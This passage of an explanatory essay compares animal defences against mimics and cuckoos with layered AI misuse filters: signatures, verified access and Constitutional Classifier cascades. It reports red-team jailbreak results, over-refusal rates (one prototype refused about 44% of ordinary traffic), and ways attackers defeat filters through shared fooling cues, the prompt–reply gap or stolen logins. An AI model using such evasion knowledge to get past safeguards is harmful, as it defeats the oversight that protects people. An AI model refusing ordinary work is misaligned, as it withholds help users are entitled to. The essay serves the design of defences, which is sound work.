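Digital signatures have this property, though they work differently from egg signatures. A camera or image generator calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file, and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The device can sign a file in a moment, but if the cryptography is sound, forging a valid signature without the secret key would take impractically long. A signature copied from another file fails the check because the files have different hashes.

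A valid digital signature rules out undetected changes after signing and false claims about which key signed the file. It doesn't rule out a staged scene or a signed photograph of a screen that displays a fake. Anyone who steals a key or takes control of a signing device can sign whatever they like. A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most pictures were never signed and people can remove signatures.

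Provenance is also evidence only of an image's origin. Both genuine photographs and artificial images can be abusive or harmless. A filter that treated signed files more leniently would acquire a new spurious cue, and people with harmful pictures would have a reason to get them signed.

### Verified access

Operators can also check the sender. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic let organisations apply for a model with fewer safeguards.

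A defender and an attacker can send identical requests to find a software flaw, so even a better reading of the text would not tell them apart. An application for access can include other evidence. An established hospital laboratory already has staff, premises and a public record, and can show them with little extra effort. An attacker would have to build a convincing organisation, get a job in a real one or steal a login.

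Verification keeps out anonymous senders, but also harmless people without institutional backing, such as independent security researchers. It also identifies only the applicant, who may not be the person typing. An approved organisation can have a malicious employee or share its login too widely.

The threshold formula can be used to estimate how often an attacker with a stolen login would get past the filter. In the first worked example, one request in 1,000 was harmful and both error rates were 6.7%. Suppose that only one request in 100,000 from verified organisations is harmful and everything else stays the same. The best threshold then rises from 1.5 to about 3.0, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.12%, which is much better for legitimate researchers. But the filter now misses 51% of harmful requests, so the attacker would get about half of them through at the first attempt. An operator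 who relaxes the filter for verified users therefore needs a way to detect misused accounts and shut them down.

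## Checking in several stages

Verifying the sender and filtering the request are separate checks, and a harmful request has to pass both to get through. Operators can add more checks, and many animals also check more than once. A quick check is easy to fool, but a careful one takes time or computing power that the receiver may not have.

### Speed and accuracy

Bees, mice and people make fewer mistakes when they have longer to decide, because evidence builds up over time. But a bird that hesitates over a striped insect may lose it. Chittka and Osorio argue that this risk affects how good a mimic has to be.

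Suppose a bird can tell a hoverfly from a wasp with a *d*′ of 1 in one glance, and that it averages the evidence from several glances with independent errors. Its *d*′ grows with the square root of the number of glances, reaching 2 after four and 3 after nine. With the threshold halfway between the two insects, the error rate falls from 31% to 16% and then to 6.7%. If the glances share some of their errors, perhaps because the bird always sees the insect from the same side, extra glances help less. With a correlation of 0.25 between glances, *d*′ cannot exceed 2, however many glances the bird takes.

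A longer look helps more if it reveals new cues. A bird with time for only one glance probably relies on the most salient cue, typically colour. A slower look could add pattern and shape, and so expose a crude mimic. Rubin and Kawahara name both limited time and overshadowing as weaknesses that crude mimics exploit, though Chittka and Osorio do not claim that a hurried bird relies on the most salient cue.

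Chittka and Osorio predicted that even a poor mimic may escape while the predator is still deciding, and that a hurried predator will avoid anything that resembles dangerous prey. They had no data from birds to test these predictions, but they proposed offering birds bitter red prey, edible red-orange prey and edible blue prey. Birds short of time should take only the blue prey, although this halves their intake. If they do, a mimic good enough to need a second look is already safe, and a closer likeness would not protect it further.

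### Successive defences against brood parasites

Hosts of brood parasites can spread their checks over several weeks. They can attack the adult parasite, reject its egg or reject its chick.

Trnka, Prokop and Grim (2012), in *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, placed a stuffed cuckoo and a stuffed dove near the nests of 17 pairs of great reed warblers in Slovakia. All 17 pairs attacked the cuckoo, while 71% never touched the dove. Tests with altered dummies showed that the cuckoo's yellow eye was the main cue. Its barred underparts mattered much less, perhaps because warblers usually arrive from above and can't see them.

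Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the egg stage in *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition* by adding a model egg to each of 404 Oriental reed warbler nests in China. The birds threw out 250 of the eggs and deserted another 40 nests. At 15 nests they pecked the model egg but failed to remove it, so a foreign egg can stay in the nest even when the host recognises it.

Fewer hosts are known to reject chicks. A female superb fairy-wren may stop feeding a cuckoo chick and start a new nest. According to the University of Cambridge, she recognises the chick because it is alone in the nest, and is more likely to reject it if its begging call sounds wrong. *Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) describes gerygones, small Australasian birds that pick up live cuckoo chicks and throw them out of the nest.

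Earlier defences usually save more. A host that drives off the adult cuckoo keeps its whole clutch, while one that acts only after the cuckoo has laid may damage its own eggs when removing the cuckoo's. Reed warblers did this in 8 of 17 ejections in one English experiment, although the experiment used hard model eggs, which may have made damage more likely. A common cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs and young soon after it hatches, so rejecting it later saves only the effort of raising it. Some gerygones avoid this loss by removing cuckoo chicks almost as soon as they hatch.

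A strong early defence can also weaken selection for later ones. Suppose parasites lay in 20% of nests and hosts reject 90% of the eggs. Only 2% of nests then contain a parasite chick, so an ability to reject chicks is useful a tenth as often as it would be without egg rejection. Grim calls this the "rarer enemy effect". Chick rejection should therefore evolve mostly in hosts that accept cuckoo eggs, as gerygones do, perhaps because the dark eggs are hard to see in their domed nests. Dillenseger (2024), in *Active defence mechanisms in brood parasitism hosts*, finds that each host species seems to reject either eggs or chicks, but not both. But Grim points out that few researchers have looked carefully for chick rejection, so it may be more common than it appears.

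Developers could run into a similar problem. If the first filter stops nearly every attack, few attacks reach the second, and its faults may go unnoticed. Unlike a bird population, though, a developer can test the second filter on attacks that the first would stop.

### How a warning changes the next check

Seeing a parasite can make a host more suspicious of the eggs in its nest, as it did with prinias. In *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, Thorogood and Davies (2013) measured this in reed warblers at Wicken Fen in England, using model eggs that resembled the warblers' own. In 1985 and 1986, the birds rejected the model egg at 1 of 25 nests. When they had first seen a dummy cuckoo at the nest, they rejected the egg at 9 of 23 nests.

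Cuckoos then became scarce, and the share of nests they parasitised fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. By then, the warblers rejected the egg at 3 of 26 nests without a dummy cuckoo and 1 of 14 with one, so seeing a cuckoo no longer had a detectable effect on rejection.

A cuckoo at the nest may be ambiguous evidence when cuckoos are rare, partly because cuckoos look like hawks. In *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, Thorogood and Davies (2016) showed 82 pairs of warblers either a model cuckoo or a harmless model parrot at their own nest, and one or the other on a neighbour's territory, with recorded alarm calls. Egg rejection increased only when the warblers had seen a model cuckoo in both places. In a second experiment, seeing a model cuckoo twice at their own nest did not have the same effect.

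An obvious foreign egg can also serve as a warning. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), grey bushchats rejected a blue model egg at 1 of 18 nests, but at 6 of 11 nests where they had just thrown out a plain white egg. However, the birds in the second group were further into incubation, and too few birds accepted the white egg for a comparison.

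In all these cases, the result of one check changes the threshold for the next. A filter can do the same if a suspicious score from the first stage counts towards the final decision.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. The reply classifier scored the reply at every token and could stop it partway through. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, so the developers could cover a new danger by revising the list and retraining.

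In a sample of prompts from human testers, 14% of attempts succeeded against the model with only its safety training. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

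Sharma and colleagues then trained less restrictive classifiers for chemical weapons. These added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, they reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%. Human testers did not try to defeat this version, so the study doesn't show that one system could have both a low refusal rate and strong resistance to determined human attackers.

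Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the two-classifier design and compared it with three newer ones. They counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers |
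|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, and in about 1,700 hours no tester found a method that answered all eight questions. But that rate is imprecise because it is based on one vulnerability. Its 95% interval is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the oldest design's rate of 0.019. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked across the questions against the third system, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

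The rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% must have come from something other than staging, such as different thresholds or rules.

### Why the stages save so much

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per item, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f* of items, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂

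In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole system therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that.

A probe removes nearly all of that first-stage computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe in their final system sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the total computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

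Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on ended in a refusal. The final score for every exchange passed on gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, so the probe's result still counts, much as having seen a cuckoo still affects how a warbler judges an egg.

Human review could be a third stage, although Cunningham and colleagues do not describe one. Out of a million queries, their probe would send 55,000 to the second stage, and the whole system would refuse 500. A small team could read the 500 but not the 55,000, though rarely before the user expected an answer. Human review is therefore better suited to appeals and decisions about accounts than to stopping a reply in progress.

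The system also has to act on what it detects. While people were testing the original prototype, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the reply classifier had flagged harmful content. The warblers that pecked an egg but couldn't remove it failed in a similar way.

### Reading the prompt and reply together

The reply "double the amount and leave it overnight" might be about bread dough or something dangerous. Suppose it is about dough 999 times in 1,000. A filter that checks only the reply can't flag the dangerous case without also flagging the other 999, but the prompt will usually reveal the subject. A prompt can also look harmless until the reply makes its purpose clear.

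Cunningham and colleagues found that people had exploited this gap in the old design. Their replacement reads the prompt, then keeps reassessing the whole exchange as the reply appears. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it cost 50% more to run.

Disguises also made the model less useful. Two methods of evading the old design reduced its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers might find methods that reduce accuracy less.

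### When both stages make the same mistake

Suppose two stages each miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Their combined error rates depend on how the stages are arranged and whether they make mistakes on the same items.

| Error | Either stage can block | Second stage sees only what the first flags |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, if errors are independent | 1% | 19% |
| Misses, if errors are the same | 10% | 10% |
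| False alarms, if errors are independent | 2% | 0.01% |
| False alarms, if errors are the same | 1% | 1% |

The separate prompt and reply classifiers follow the first arrangement. A harmful item has to get past both, so if each independently misses 10% of harmful items, 1% get through. If the same cue fools both classifiers, the second won't catch the items that the first missed because of that cue.

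In the second arrangement, a harmful item gets through if either stage misses it. The first stage misses 10%, and the second misses a tenth of the remaining 90%, for a total of 19%. The second stage can't catch items that never reach it, so the first stage needs a low threshold. If the first stage missed only 1%, the total would fall to 10.9%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their two-classifier cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. Their probe also keeps scoring as the reply grows, so it can still send an exchange to the second stage if it looked harmless at the start.

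Most real cases lie between fully independent and identical errors. Suppose that either stage can block, and that 5% of harmful items carry a cue that always fools both. To miss 10% overall, each stage must also miss about 5.3% of the other items. If those remaining errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3%

This is more than five times the 1% a developer would expect if the stages' errors were independent. If attackers learned to put the cue in every harmful item, all of them would get through, even though each stage caught 90% in the original test.

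### Measuring dependence

A developer can measure how often two stages make the same mistakes by running both on every item in a labelled test set, including items that one stage would normally stop from reaching the other. Suppose each stage misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 10 items. If both miss 60, the second stage misses 60% of the items that the first missed, six times its overall rate. The correlation between their misses is then (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.56.

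Sharma and colleagues' figures aren't enough to tell whether the prompt and reply classifiers shared mistakes. About a quarter of the attempts that succeeded with only the prompt classifier in place still succeeded after the researchers added the reply classifier, but the comparison also requires the success rate with only the reply classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues instead used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the same items from least to most suspicious. On attacks from human testers, the probe's ranking agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did. They chose the weights for each pair on the comparison data, which may inflate the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe.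 Rank correlation covers all the items, though, so two classifiers can agree on the obvious cases and still differ on those near the threshold, or the reverse.

In the 2016 study, Thorogood and Davies asked a similar question about hosts by comparing warbler pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo with pairs that did not. Two of the 10 pairs that mobbed it rejected an egg, compared with 3 of the other 8. Thorogood and Davies suggest that mobbing and egg rejection are independent, but 18 pairs are too few to rule out a substantial link.

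In a deployed cascade, the operator can also send a random sample of unflagged items to the second stage to look for the first stage's misses. The sample has to be large. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 10% of those, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged items will contain only about one miss. Sampling more heavily just below the first stage's threshold would probably find more misses, but not the harmful items that scored far below it.
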